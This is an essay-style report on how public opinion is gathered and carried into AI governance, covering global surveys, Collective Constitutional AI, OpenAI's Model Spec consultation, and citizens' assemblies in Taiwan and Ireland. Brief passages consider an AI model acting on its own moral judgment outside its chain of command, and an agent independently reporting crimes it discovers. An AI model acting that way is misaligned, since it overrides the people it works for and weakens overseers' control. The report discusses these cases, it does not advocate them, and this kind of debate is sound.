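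The survey company Prolific recruits the participants, using a method that Banks (2025) explains on the company's website in *How the Collective Intelligence Project is democratizing AI development*. Prolific divides the world into regions and gives each one a share of places equal to its share of the world's population. It also balances the sample by country and sex where it has many members. In regions where it has few, it gives places to whoever signs up first, so one or two countries can fill most of them.

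Participants answer in their own words, in one of seven languages. The Remesh software translates the answers and shows some of them to other participants, who vote on them. Remesh then predicts the missing votes and ranks the answers by expected agreement. This lets organisers estimate how widely people accept a reason, in addition to counting how many chose an option. In *Democratic Policy Development using Collective Dialogues and AI*, Konya, Schirch and colleagues (2023) extended the method by using bridging to find points of consensus, having GPT-4 turn these into policy clauses, and revising the draft with experts and the public before a final vote.

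More than 6,000 people in 70 countries took part in the first seven rounds, according to the Collective Intelligence Project's *How the World Lives with AI*. The project's *Built on Shared Knowledge* gives the results of the eighth round, in which 1,041 people in 64 countries answered questions about how the world should share the wealth that AI creates.

The organisers describe the participants in the first seven rounds as a representative sample of the globe, but say the eighth round is not a nationally representative poll. It averaged 16 people per country, which is too few for one. Two-thirds of the participants were under 35, and 98% encountered AI at least once a week. The results are good evidence about young people with internet access in many countries, but weak evidence about people who rarely encounter AI.

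Conventional surveys cover fewer countries, usually with more people in each. The UN Development Programme's *2025 Global Survey on AI and Human Development* covered 21 countries in 36 languages and represents 63% of the world's population. The polling company Ipsos surveys about 30 countries every year.

### Shared aims

Participants in the eighth round of Global Dialogues said what would make AI good for their community. The three most common answers were creating and protecting jobs, making health care accessible, and improving education. Each drew only 21%, but the same three led in most regions.

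The largest majorities in the earlier rounds concerned children. About 81% of participants saw AI as a valuable educational tool, 87% feared that children would become emotionally dependent on it, and 73% wanted to actively discourage such attachments. Parents were somewhat less strict about this than other participants.

The Associated Press and the research centre NORC polled US adults in October 2026. The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) reports that about eight in ten thought it very or extremely important for the government to keep AI under human control. Nearly as many said the same about protecting workers, and most Democrats and most Republicans agreed on both.

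These aims resemble the goods on MacAskill's list, which probably explains why they are popular in such different places.

Many people also have mixed feelings about AI. Ipsos' *Global Attitudes on AI 2026* (2026), which covers 32 countries, found that excitement and nervousness were almost equally common, and that often the same people felt both. In the eighth round of Global Dialogues, 72% said that AI had improved their daily lives, while 60% expected it to make good jobs scarcer. Many people therefore want both the benefits of AI and protection from its harms, which makes a goal that combines the two more realistic than if different groups wanted each.

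### Disputed means

Participants in the eighth round also chose between two futures in which AI does most tasks. In one, everyone has a guaranteed job with shorter hours. In the other, everyone has a guaranteed income and work is no longer central. Fifty-two percent chose the future with guaranteed jobs, and 39% chose the one with guaranteed income.

People disagreed much more about the reasons than about the choice. One participant wrote that a guaranteed income would "breed laziness, corruption, and decadence". About 75% of participants in Indonesia agreed, compared with 10% of Buddhist participants. The exact gap is uncertain because both groups must have been small and Remesh predicts some of the votes. Another participant, who could not decide, wrote that a guaranteed income gives people freedom, while work often gives them purpose and company. That answer got far more support, with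 72% agreement.

Reasons also matter when people agree on a policy. In the same round, 46% thought people should share in AI's benefits because AI is built on shared human knowledge, and 32% because AI takes people's jobs. Only 13% wanted payment for the use of their personal data in training. The Collective Intelligence Project points out that compensation for lost jobs suggests temporary help for the workers affected. A claim based on shared knowledge more naturally leads to permanent payments for everyone. Two people could therefore both vote for "sharing the wealth" but disagree about who should be paid and for how long.

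Most Americans think AI is advancing too quickly. In February 2026, 63% said so and 2% said it was advancing too slowly, according to Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026). The Associated Press poll in October found 64% saying too quickly and 8% too slowly. The size of the gap between the parties is less clear. In October, about three-quarters of Democrats and half of Republicans thought AI was developing too fast, whereas a few months earlier YouGov (2026) had found 71% of Democrats and 66% of Republicans.

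A slower pace can also conflict with other things people want. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026), a September poll of 2,051 adults, found that very few people wanted to stop AI completely and many more wanted to slow it down. Most also thought the US must develop AI faster than China. The US can do both only if China slows down too, or if the US has enough of a lead to give some of it up.

In an earlier poll, from December 2025, voters had to choose between two approaches to AI. Eight in ten preferred careful development that manages the risks, and two in ten preferred rapid development to stay ahead of countries like China, according to Fox News' *Voters say go slow on AI development*. The result suggests that caution matters more to most Americans than staying ahead, although few people would say they oppose being careful.

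### Who should decide

In the same Fox News poll, 28% of respondents said the technology industry should oversee AI, while 26% chose state governments, 24% Congress and 11% the president. About one in ten wanted no regulation.

*The public wants a say in AI development* (Gold, 2026) reports what looks like much broader agreement. In a September poll, both Democratic and Republican voters said the American public, not Silicon Valley billionaires, should decide the future of AI. But the public is an easy choice over billionaires, and the poll was for a new organisation launched by Alex Bores, a politician the AI industry had campaigned against. The poll also does not show how voters think the public should decide.

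The eighth round of Global Dialogues covered who should run a worldwide fund for sharing AI's wealth. While 52% preferred a small team of experts for a new fund, 69% preferred a large representative council for one that operates worldwide. Only 34% wanted the council's members chosen mainly by election, while 48% wanted them chosen for their expertise and 11% wanted governments to appoint them. For such a fund, people seem to want a body that resembles the public but isn't elected by it, which is close to what a mini-public offers.

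Low trust in governments may explain part of this. In the eighth round, only 27% of participants trusted their government to do what is right, and 56% distrusted it. The organisers have drawn more attention to the finding that 58% of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Banks instead reports that 58% trust chatbots and 30% trust their representatives. If Banks is right, the data do not show how many people trust chatbots more than their representatives. Either way, the participants use AI far more than most people do, and only about 34% trusted the companies that make it.

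International surveys show no obvious candidate to regulate AI for the whole world. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* cites a 2025 Pew survey of 25 countries. In the median country, 53% of people trusted the European Union to regulate AI effectively, compared with 37% for the United States and 27% for China, the two countries whose companies lead AI development.

### Where countries and regions differ

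The table shows answers from the eighth round of Global Dialogues alongside answers from Ipsos surveys that Stanford HAI reports. The questions with the smallest differences between countries are near the top.

| Question | Overall | Variation |
|---|---|---|
| Should companies have to disclose when products use AI? | 79% agree | Similar view in all 30 countries |
| What should your community get if AI automates many jobs? | 57% choose free public services | Little variation between regions |
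| Guaranteed jobs or guaranteed income? | 52% jobs, 39% income | North America: 47% and 41% |
| Advance science through AI, or protect industries through regulation? | 58% science, 41% protection | Science: 71% in Nigeria, 46% in India |
| Why should people share in AI's wealth? | 46% shared knowledge, 32% lost jobs | Middle East and North Africa: 50% lost jobs |
| Do you trust your government to regulate AI responsibly? | 54% yes | 81% in Singapore, 31% in the US |

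The 50-point gap in the last row matters most for a common policy. A proposal to give national regulators new powers might reassure people in Singapore but alarm people in the US, even if both want the same protection.

Optimism about AI also varies by region, and it does not simply rise with wealth. People in southeast Asia tend to be more excited about AI than people in Europe and North America. In Global Dialogues, 80% of participants in sub-Saharan Africa thought it likely that AI's benefits would reach their region, the highest share of any region. They were also the most interested in having AI tools for their communities, though they worried that these would not suit local languages and cultures. Participants in richer regions preferred working less to earning more, while those in south Asia and sub-Saharan Africa preferred earning more. A global goal such as "AI should shorten the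 working week" would therefore appeal mostly to people who already earn enough.

### How firm the agreement is

Broad questions tend to produce broad agreement. For example, 57% of participants wanted free public services for their community, and only 10% chose cash. But when the same participants were asked how a global AI fund should deliver its resources, 67% chose cash sent straight to people, and only 9% chose government grants or better public services. The organisers suspect that people want public services but do not trust their governments to provide them. Nearly half also named corruption as a concern about such a fund. The wording may have contributed too, since people could reasonably want a free clinic from their own state and cash from a distant fund. Whatever the reason, a campaigner for either policy could cite one of these answers as a mandate.

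Support also falls when pollsters mention a downside. RealClearPolling's *Americans See More Risk Than Reward From Artificial Intelligence* describes a Politico poll in which 37% of Americans supported a new data centre in their area. Support fell to 23% if the centre would add $5 a month to their energy bills, and to 12% if it would add $50. Support for slower AI development could also fall if the question mentioned a delayed medicine or a lost lead over China. People who say AI is moving too fast may not care enough to act on that view. In the poll that Gold reports, AI came last when voters said which of 13 issues they cared about.

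Finally, people may change their minds once they have thought about a question. In Meta's 2023 deliberative poll, Brazilians' support for chatbots that secretly use past conversations fell by 1.15 points out of 10. *The Challenge of Scaling Deliberation* warns that most people will never be motivated to consider an issue under such good conditions. Many have not yet formed a view. In a 2025 survey cited by Stanford HAI, more than a third of Americans were unsure whether federal regulation of AI would go too far or not far enough.

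Global Dialogues falls between a poll and a deliberation. Participants read and judge other people's reasons, but in half an hour they have little time to consider evidence or cross-examine experts. The process can show that people disagree about whether a guaranteed income makes people lazy, but not whether they would still disagree after seeing the results of trials.

### An earlier attempt to ask the world

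The UN had already tried to find goals for humanity by asking people. Its MY World survey ran from December 2012 until governments adopted the Sustainable Development Goals in September 2015. Sénit, Biermann and Kalfagianni (2017) describe in *The Representativeness of Global Deliberation* how people chose the six issues, out of 16, that would make the most difference to their lives, or added one of their own. They could vote online, by text message or on paper. This format has an advantage over most polls about AI because people couldn't rate every issue as important.

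The survey eventually collected more than 9.7 million votes from 194 countries. *We the Peoples* (United Nations, 2014) covers the first seven million votes and ranks a good education first, followed by better health care, better job opportunities, and an honest and responsive government. The UN concluded that people everywhere wanted the same things and were "truly united".

The top three are almost the same as what Global Dialogues participants wanted from AI a decade later. This could be evidence of lasting human priorities. It could also mean that people name education, health and work whenever they are asked an open question about a better life, in which case the answers are weak evidence of what they want from AI in particular.

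The sample was not representative, despite the huge number of votes. Only 4% of the first seven million votes came from the most developed countries. According to the final results from MY World, 77% of voters were 30 or younger, and a three-month drive in Mexico City produced 1.6 million votes, about one in six of the world total. Results also differed by voting method. Access to phones and the internet ranked eighth among people who voted by mobile phone, but fifteenth among those who voted on paper.

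It is hard to tell how much the votes influenced the goals. Scoop's *'My World' Survey* reported early on that the organisers regularly presented results to the UN Secretary-General and to the working group that drafted the goals. *MYWorld2030 Toolkits*, from the UN's commission for Asia and the Pacific (ESCAP), still presents the survey as a way people helped to "define the global goals". Governments did include accountable institutions, which voters had ranked highly and the previous set of goals had lacked. But action on climate change ranked last of the 16 issues and still got its own goal. The list of issues also came partly from existing plans for the goals, according to Sano Sansar, a group that publicised the survey. Some overlap between the votes and the goals was therefore inevitable.

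The influence of organised groups is easier to trace. IDDRI, a French research institute, followed the negotiations over the goal on inequality, which negotiators merged into the goal on poverty in mid-2014. Within 48 hours, 175 organisations signed a declaration against the merger, which helped restore inequality as a separate goal. The organisations had much less success with the goal's content. They wanted a target that would narrow the gap between the richest 10% and the poorest 40%, but governments agreed only that the incomes of the poorest 40% should grow faster than average by 2030. That target does not limit wealth at the top and lets inequality keep rising until 2029.

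*Leaving no one behind*, a study of the same negotiations, found that civil society had more influence through informal, exclusive meetings than through open ones, especially early on. A mass consultation on AI could face the same problem, because negotiators may find the most inclusive channels easiest to ignore. Sénit and colleagues compared MY World with two smaller consultations and found that neither open access nor a large budget reliably made a consultation more legitimate. They considered clear objectives, enough time for participants, and a formal link to the negotiations more promising.

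## Carrying public judgements into AI models

The organisers of MY World could only hand their results to negotiators. An AI company can act on a consultation more directly. Developers write down how they want a model to behave and train it to follow that text, so if the public changes the text, the model should change too. Anthropic tried this in 2023 and OpenAI in 2025, and both published enough detail to show how much their staff still decided.

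### Training a model on the public's principles

Anthropic's Constitutional AI method uses a list of principles in plain English, called a constitution. A language model compares two replies to the same prompt and picks the one that better fits a principle from the list. Developers then use many of these choices to train a model to give replies that fit the principles.

Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024), in *Collective Constitutional AI*, describe how Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project had members of the public write the principles:

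1. A survey company recruited 1,002 US adults to match the population by age, gender, income and region. The team screened out people who had never read about or discussed generative AI, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data.
2. The team wrote 21 seed statements to show participants what a usable rule looked like. Seven of them drew on Anthropic's existing constitution.
3. On a modified version of Polis, participants had to vote on 30 statements before they could add their own. They cast 38,252 votes and submitted 1,127 statements.
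4. Moderators removed duplicates and anything nonsensical, offensive or irrelevant, which left 275 statements.
5. Polis found two opinion groups, and the team ranked the statements by group-informed consensus. It worked down the list until it had 95 distinct ideas, the same number as in Anthropic's constitution.
6. Staff merged similar statements and reworded them as instructions. "AI should be respectful" became "Choose the response that is most respectful".
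7. Anthropic trained one model on the public constitution and another on its own, with the same data and settings for both.

The cut-off in step 5 was a consensus score of 0.723. If there were two groups, a statement could reach it with 85% agreement in each, or with 95% in one and just over 76% in the other.

About half of the concepts in the public constitution also appeared in Anthropic's. The public constitution put more weight on objectivity and on making answers easy to understand, including for people with disabilities. Its principles also more often described what the model should do than what it should avoid.

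| Test | Public constitution | Anthropic's constitution |
|---|---|---|
| Language understanding and knowledge (MMLU) | 72.3% | 72.4% |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | 85.6% | 85.2% |
| Social bias (BBQ) | Less biased in all nine categories | More biased in all nine |
| Helpfulness, as rated by people | 6 | 8 |
| Harmlessness, as rated by people | 0 | 22 |

The last two rows use the Elo scale from chess. A 22-point lead means that raters would prefer the leading model about 53% of the time, and this lead was only just statistically significant. The public's principles therefore reduced the model's ability little, if at all.

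The bias test uses questions that the model lacks the information to answer, to check whether it falls back on stereotypes. Bias fell, particularly on disability, which fits the public's principle about accessibility. The two models differed only in their constitutions, so the constitution probably caused the drop. But Huang and colleagues compared only one pair of models, so nobody knows how much the scores would vary if Anthropic repeated the training. They also had no direct way to measure whether a model follows its constitution.

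On a test of political opinions, the model with the public constitution matched Americans' views slightly less well than the other model did, by two to three percentage points for every group from very conservative to very liberal. Huang and colleagues think this is because the public model more often declined to give an opinion. The result is consistent with participants' request for an impartial chatbot, which need not share their politics. The same emphasis on objectivity seems to have made the model more willing to answer factual questions. When asked whether the moon landing was faked, it explained the evidence that the landing was real, while the model with Anthropic's constitution refused to answer.

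### What staff decided along the way

Huang and colleagues are unusually open about how many choices they made. They doubt that the seed statements affected the result much, since participants added so many others. They are probably right, but Polis is normally more likely to show people statements that early voters liked, so a popular seed statement could have had an early advantage.

Moderation mattered more. The team rejected the statement "The AI should report illegal activity" because the model had no way to report anything. That was reasonable for a chatbot in 2023. Agents can now send emails and use other software, so the same statement would raise a serious question about what a model should do when it discovers a crime.

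The team chose the figure of 95 ideas for practical rather than democratic reasons, because a constitution of similar length and density was less likely to disrupt training and made the two models easier to compare. The team also considered keeping every statement and weighting each by its consensus score, which would have given divisive principles some influence instead of none.

Merging statements also changed their weight. "Harmless" appears six times in Anthropic's constitution, so it can influence training more often than an idea that appears once. The team removed such repetition from the public's list, so every principle counted equally even if participants cared far more about some than others. The team did not ask participants what should happen when principles conflict, and left that to the model. Such conflicts could be sharp, for example between the seed statements that the AI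 should prioritise marginalised communities and that it should protect free speech even when confronted with offensive content.

Participants rarely disagreed strongly. For the median statement, the gap between agree and disagree votes was 75 percentage points, which Huang and colleagues think suggests that public input could cross partisan lines. They also concede that people may agree on a principle but disagree about how to apply it. Participants saw no examples of model behaviour, so the votes can't show how much of the agreement would have remained if they had.

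The experiment produced a research model. *Democratic AI is Possible* (Ovadya, Redman and colleagues, 2024) reports that Anthropic later used one of the public's clauses to train a model it released, citing the 2025 documentation for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. The public's overall influence on that model is hard to judge from this, because Anthropic's constitution already covered about half of what participants wanted.

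### OpenAI asks about its Model Spec

OpenAI began by funding methods for public input through its Democratic Inputs to AI programme, which supported ten teams that built prototypes in 2023. The moral graph was one result. The separate alignment assembly that June had a more practical aim. Andresen reported at the time that the public's ranked list of risks was supposed to inform model tests and release criteria. Looking back on early experiments across the field, Rose says that people saw many of them as "nice to have" and that they were easy to keep separate from core decisions.

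In 2025, OpenAI consulted about 1,000 people in 19 countries on its Model Spec, the public document that sets out how its models should behave (OpenAI, *Collective alignment*, 2025). A third of the participants were in the US. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their answers in their own language.

Participants each ranked four replies to each of five to 20 prompts and gave their reasons, without reading the Spec. OpenAI had selected prompts where people might reasonably disagree about the best reply. It then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same replies according to the Spec.

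People agreed with the model's rankings about 80% of the time. If agreement was measured on pairs of replies, random guessing would give 50%. The figure also depends on how the model interprets the Spec, which is vague. For example, the rule to "generally fulfill requests from any point on the opinion spectrum" could justify several different rankings. OpenAI acknowledges that the model's earlier training on human preferences probably influenced its interpretation, and this could make the Spec look more popular than it is.

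Agreement was high on honesty, fairness and objectivity. Disagreements clustered around political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories.

OpenAI turned these disagreements into proposals in two ways. In the automated version, a model looked for patterns, suggested new wording and kept wording that brought its rankings closer to the participants'. In the other, a researcher read the responses and wrote proposals, and a model checked the proposals against the participants' reasons. The researcher picked up subtler points, including one about indirect signs of suicidal intent, but this approach would be too slow for a much larger consultation. OpenAI did not ask participants whether the final proposals matched what they had meant.

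Staff then decided which proposals to accept. OwnYourAI's *Enterprise AI Analysis* (2025), a software vendor's summary of the consultation, gives the wording of one adopted change. The old rule allowed "general persuasive political content", while the new one allows political content for a broad or unspecified audience, regardless of the politician, party or campaign. Both rule out exploiting the characteristics of a person or group to manipulate them.

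OpenAI did not make two other changes that many participants favoured. LLMBase's *OpenAI Collective Alignment Model Spec Update* (2025) reports that OpenAI refused to allow more tailored political content because of the risk of large-scale individual targeting, and put off allowing erotica for consenting adults until it had done more research and product work.

The political change that OpenAI accepted is mostly a clarification, while these two requests would have changed what its models do. OpenAI's refusal of the request on political targeting is still defensible, because participants considered each prompt in isolation, and a tailored message that looks harmless in one conversation could be dangerous across millions of them. But OpenAI could have explained that danger to the participants and asked them again, to find out whether the public and the company really disagreed.

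### Who approves the rules now

The version of the rules that followed, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), gives every instruction one of five levels of authority:

| Level | Who can set it | Who can override it |
|---|---|---|
| Root | OpenAI, in the Spec and its detailed policies | Nobody |
| System | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Developer | Businesses that build on the model, with some defaults from OpenAI | OpenAI and those businesses |
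| User | The person using it, with some defaults from OpenAI | Anyone above, and the user by explicit request |
| Guideline | OpenAI | Developers and users, even by implication |

A user who asks a model to talk like a pirate, for instance, overrides the guideline against swearing without having to mention it. OpenAI said during the consultation that the higher the level a public proposal affected, the less likely it was to adopt the proposal. The public therefore has the most influence over defaults that individual users can already change.

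*Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (OpenAI, March 2026) describes how OpenAI revises its Model Spec. Any employee can propose a change, and a group drawn from several departments approves the final text. Public feedback is one of several inputs, and OpenAI says this feedback has led to many changes since 2024.

OpenAI trains its models to follow the Spec, so public comments have had some effect on the products people use. But OpenAI's staff wrote and approved the Spec, and the company says its models do not yet follow it fully. Training can lag behind a new rule or teach the wrong behaviour. OpenAI now publishes a set of tests for the Spec, and newer models comply better than older ones. Outsiders could use such tests to check whether a change the public requested has reached the model.

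OpenAI says that benefiting humanity is the company's goal and that it does not want its models to pursue that goal on their own. It wants them to follow the chain of command even when some people dislike the result, because otherwise OpenAI would be deciding what is good for society in a vast range of conversations. OpenAI would therefore not instruct models in the Spec to pursue even a goal that all of humanity shared. This is a sensible precaution against a model acting on its own moral views, but it also means that a shared goal can influence OpenAI's models only through the people who write the rules.

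Independent groups can publish tests of AI models without the developer's permission. A developer can ignore a bad score, but customers and journalists might not. Agnew, research director of the Collective Intelligence Project, describes using answers from Global Dialogues to check how well models predict the responses of particular groups. The project is also building a test of whether agents act as people prefer, including how they trade off speed against asking permission. The prediction test has a narrower use, because a model can predict what people in Kenya want without acting on it.

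### Rules for the model and rules for the company

Anthropic invited participants to "Help us pick rules for our AI Chatbot!", according to its *Public constitution from the Collective Constitutional AI public input process* (2023). Anyone who answered had already accepted that there would be a chatbot and that Anthropic would build it. OpenAI narrowed the question further by choosing the prompts.

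Neither format could have produced the testing rule, which would give outside testers a frontier model for six months before its release. A constitution or a Spec covers how a model should answer, not when a company may sell it. Huang and colleagues warn that their method does not cover a company's organisational or governance decisions, and that it could do harm by distracting from them.

A single set of rules is also a poor fit for the whole world. The public constitution came only from Americans, and OpenAI's consultation left out everyone who cannot read English. OpenAI suggests that it could one day offer several sets of defaults for different value systems. But under the 2025 Spec, local versions of ChatGPT can depart only from guidelines, unless the law requires more. This helps protect users from local distortions of the facts, because truthfulness ranks one level above guidelines,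 but it gives less room to communities that want different limits on what a model may say.

OpenAI accepts that a model's defaults are powerful and says it wants the public to help shape them, while letting people adjust much of the behaviour to suit themselves. It argues that staff must weigh risks that participants cannot see, and that publishing the rules lets anyone object and forces the company to change them openly. These are good reasons to publish the rules and let experts review proposals, but they do not explain why the company should have the last word on decisions that affect people who never use its products. Ovadya and colleagues think the case for a public decision is strongest when the effects are large, hard to avoid and felt by third parties. Their examples include the safety standard a model must meet before release.

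### Levels of commitment

Ovadya and colleagues propose a scale for how much power a company or government has handed over, modelled on the levels of automation in self-driving cars. They illustrate it with rules on how AI systems may persuade people:

| Level | What happens to the rules on persuasion |
|---|---|
| 0 | The company writes them alone |
| 1 | The company asks the public for recommendations when it wants them, and interprets them as it likes |
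| 2 | A public process writes finished rules, which take effect unless the company amends or vetoes them by a procedure or criteria fixed in advance |
| 3 | The public's rules are binding, unless a procedure fixed in advance finds them infeasible |
| 4 | A binding process also starts automatically, for example when the company is about to deploy a new model |
| 5 | Public bodies also decide when and how these processes take place, with checks on one another |

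They place Collective Constitutional AI and Meta's Community Forums at level 1. OpenAI's consultation belongs there too, because the company chose when to hold it and staff interpreted the results. Moving up the scale depends more on what a company commits to in advance than on better technology. With the same participants and software, Anthropic could have reached level 2 by fixing its criteria for merging, rewording and rejecting statements beforehand, and level 3 by also promising to adopt the result.

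At least one company, Meta, has promised to follow an independent body's decisions. Its Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts on Meta's platforms, which Ovadya and colleagues count as level 4. The board's advice on broader policy is not binding and counts as level 1. The board was not designed to represent the public, so it shows only that a company can give up its veto over some decisions.

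A higher level is not always better. Ovadya and colleagues would also assess the quality of the process, whether the company can bind itself legally and technically, and whether the public knows about the process and trusts it. Collective Constitutional AI would have been a weak basis for binding rules, since participants did not deliberate and all came from one country. A company could start with a narrower commitment, such as one that lasts two years or until a model passes a particular benchmark.

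Some critics say that people should choose for themselves how to use AI. Ovadya and colleagues agree for most decisions, but not for those with serious effects on others. Other critics object that public processes would slow companies down and help undemocratic rivals. Ovadya and colleagues reply that these processes can be fast if somebody invests in them, which is plausible for a vote on a chatbot's principles but untested for a decision to release a frontier model. They also argue that sharing some decisions would cost shareholders less than regulation, a forced break-up or a loss of public trust. But a company that doesn't expect any of these to happen has little financial reason to go beyond level 1.

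The exception for infeasible rules at level 3 could also bring the veto back. A company might call six months of outside testing infeasible because a competitor would release first. An outside body would have to judge such claims, and it would need the company's technical and financial information to do so. Rose mentions a possible "People's Constitutional AI Council" that would move from public input to public oversight, but doesn't set out its powers. If one company gave such a council the final say over releases, the public would control far more than how a chatbot responds, but only at that company.

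## Carrying public judgements into law and international institutions

If one AI company let the public decide when it may release a model, its competitors could carry on as before. A law binds every company that operates in a country, and a treaty can extend the same rule to many countries. But legislators or diplomats first have to adopt what the public proposes, and most public processes leave them free to ignore it.

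### Five routes to a decision

The routes from a public process to a public decision differ mainly in what officials have to do afterwards.

| Route | What officials have to do | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Advice | Nothing | Belgium's 2024 panel on AI |
| Duty to respond | Give a public answer | Petitions with enough signatures (typically 5,000) on Join, a website of Taiwan's government |
| Agenda-setting | Take up a topic that citizens choose | Belgium's German-speaking region, where a permanent council of citizens picks the topics for assemblies |
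| Referendum | Put a proposal to all voters | Ireland's 2018 vote on abortion |
| Delegated power | Carry out what the citizens decide | Michigan, where a commission of 13 citizens draws the electoral districts |

A duty to respond does not force officials to agree, but it makes them state reasons that journalists and opponents can criticise. A referendum goes further by letting everyone vote, which partly answers Cristina Lafont's objection that people who took no part in an assembly have no reason to defer to it. In 2017, 64% of the members of an Irish citizens' assembly voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reasons. The following year, 66% of voters chose to repeal the constitutional ban.

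Officials still control much of the process leading to a referendum. In 2024, after another assembly, Irish voters heavily rejected two amendments on the family and care. The government had chosen weaker wording on care than the assembly recommended, so voters did not get to decide on the assembly's own proposal. British Columbia's government promised in advance to hold a referendum on the electoral system its assembly proposed. In 2005, 58% voted for the proposal, but it failed because the government had set the threshold at 60%.

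Referendums also take months to organise, so they would suit a lasting rule, such as six months of outside testing for every frontier model, much better than a decision about one model.

### Taiwan and Uber

Taiwan has the longest record of turning online consultation into national rules. In 2014, protesters occupied its parliament over a trade agreement with China that critics thought the government had negotiated too secretly. Volunteers from g0v, a community of civic-minded programmers, livestreamed the occupation. Later that year a minister, Jaclyn Tsai, asked g0v to build a way for the public to discuss laws on the digital economy. The result was vTaiwan, which volunteers ran with help from civil servants.

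A typical case had four stages:

1. A ministry agreed to take part and published background material.
2. Participants voted on one another's statements, often on Polis.
3. Officials, companies and other interested parties discussed the results at a livestreamed meeting.
4. Officials drafted a rule or explained why they would not.

The best-known case began in 2015, when Uber was using drivers without taxi licences and taxi drivers were protesting. Participants in the Polis conversation agreed on points about safety, insurance and fair regulation, which Small and colleagues analysed. In 2016, the transport ministry created a new class of taxi that let licensed drivers work through an app in cars that were not yellow.

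Uber suspended its service in February 2017 after the government raised the fines for unlicensed transport, then returned two months later in partnership with car-rental companies. The ministry wrote another rule in 2019 to prevent this arrangement, and Uber's drivers moved into the taxi system. The consultation helped settle what the rules should require, but the government needed four years and the threat of large fines to make one company follow them. A government would probably need to be similarly persistent with AI developers, which can also withdraw a popular product.

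By 2018, vTaiwan had handled 26 issues, and its supporters said about 80% of them had led to government action, though "action" can mean anything from a new law to a minor change in guidance. Ministries had to agree to take part, which probably kept out the issues on which they least wanted advice. Nothing obliged them to adopt the results, and Jason Hsu, a legislator who had helped to set vTaiwan up, complained that it had no teeth.

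After 2018, ministries brought vTaiwan few major cases, and the pandemic disrupted the regular meetings that kept its volunteers together. The government put more effort into Join, where ministries must answer successful petitions but can reject what they ask for. A process like vTaiwan, which depends on volunteers and a few sympathetic ministers, can therefore lose its influence without anyone deciding to abolish it.

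### Text messages to 200,000 people

The digital ministry tried a different design in 2024, when fraudsters were using deepfakes of well-known people in online advertisements. Audrey Tang, the minister at the time, says Taiwan could not respond with top-down censorship because it values its internet freedom. According to Tang, the organisers texted 200,000 random phone numbers to ask what to do, then chose 447 people to mirror the population. Self-selection could still have skewed the group.

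The participants met online at tables of ten. Software showed transcripts, summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet people to speak and limited interruptions to five seconds. According to Tang, each of the 44 tables had to find something everyone there could live with, and only those ideas advanced.

This rule is demanding. Suppose 90% of people can live with an idea, the other 10% are spread randomly across the tables, and nobody changes their mind. A table of ten would have a 35% chance (0.9<sup>10</sup>) of having no objector, so the idea would pass at about 15 of the 44 tables. An idea that 70% can live with would pass at about one. Discussion can win objectors over, but the rule still favours ideas that offend nobody present.

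Participants supported specific measures that would cost money, such as making platforms verify advertisers and compensate victims. This may be partly because large foreign platforms would bear most of the cost, so the participants would give up little themselves. People discussing a pause in AI development would have to consider their own jobs, medicines and national security.

In July 2024, about four months after the assembly, parliament passed a law against fraud. Large advertising platforms now have to verify who places and pays for an advertisement, show this information to users, and remove fraudulent advertisements after an official notice. A platform that does not comply risks a fine and can share liability for victims' losses. In 2025, the digital ministry fined Meta over advertisements that lacked the required information.

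Parliament passed the law remarkably quickly, but the assembly was not the only reason. A 2023 law had already imposed similar duties on platforms that carried investment advertisements, few people defended fraud, and the ministry that organised the assembly wanted to act. The assembly probably made it easier to extend the rules without facing accusations of censorship. Nobody knows whether parliament would have passed a similar law without it, and most accounts of the assembly's influence come from Tang, who led the ministry.

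### Ireland's unanswered recommendation

Ireland has more experience than most countries of taking assemblies' proposals to parliament and to voters. In December 2025, a parliamentary committee recommended a citizens' assembly on AI, digitalisation and technology, according to SCL's *Irish Joint Committee on Artificial Intelligence publishes First Interim Report* (2025). The committee's 85 recommendations also included a national register of AI risks and compulsory impact assessments for high-risk systems in public services.

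The committee repeated the call in its second interim report on 9 June 2026, when the government had still not set up an assembly. In Fine Gael's *Government should establish Citizens’ Assembly on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), James Geoghegan, the committee's vice-chair and a member of that governing party, argued that the government "must" do so because AI will affect every sector.

Timing also affects what an assembly could still decide. The committee wanted a national AI office running by August 2026 and has already made detailed proposals on education, public services and disinformation. An assembly that meets after ministers have acted on these will mostly comment on choices that are hard to reverse. It could still take up questions the government has left open, such as how to share the gains if AI replaces many jobs.

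Less formal processes sometimes have more effect. In 2025, the UK's education department commissioned a consultation on generative AI in schools. Teachers used a toolkit to run discussions with more than 1,000 students, including some with additional educational needs, over six weeks. Davies writes in *Consultation Response on UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* that the students stressed the importance of their relationships with teachers, and that the project led to changes in government standards. Davies works for Connected by Data, the campaign group involved in the project, so the group is partly reporting on its own work. Still, the department asked a narrow question and could change the standards itself, a large advantage over most consultations on AI.

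### The first UN Global Dialogue

No institution has comparable power over AI worldwide. The UN General Assembly took a first step in August 2025, when it agreed by consensus to create an annual Global Dialogue on AI Governance and an independent scientific panel. Delegations from 163 countries attended the first Dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July 2026, according to the UN's *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Estimates of total attendance range from about 2,000 to more than 4,200.

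IT-Online's *UN calls for safe and inclusive AI that benefits all* (2026) reports that the organisers received more than 1,500 written submissions beforehand. Governments were the only group to put first capacity-building, which means helping countries develop and manage AI. Most other groups put safety first. The submissions came from people and organisations that chose to write, so they are weak evidence of what the public wants, but they suggest that governments may not share other participants' priorities.

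The two co-chairs, from El Salvador and Estonia, published an 18-page summary in September. UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* lists four areas of "emerging convergence":

- AI could greatly help development, if countries weigh its risks and build capacity as well as gaining access.
- Countries remain divided by unequal computing power, data, skills and institutions.
- Everyone should consider human rights, and especially the protection of children, throughout an AI system's life.
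- Nobody can govern AI alone, so cooperation between countries and "multistakeholder engagement" are necessary.

Only the last point concerns participation. "Multistakeholder" usually refers to companies, charities, universities and technical bodies, whose representatives speak for an interest, but members of a mini-public represent only themselves and can change their minds after hearing the evidence. None of the four points includes a role for citizens chosen by lot, or a way for their conclusions to reach governments.

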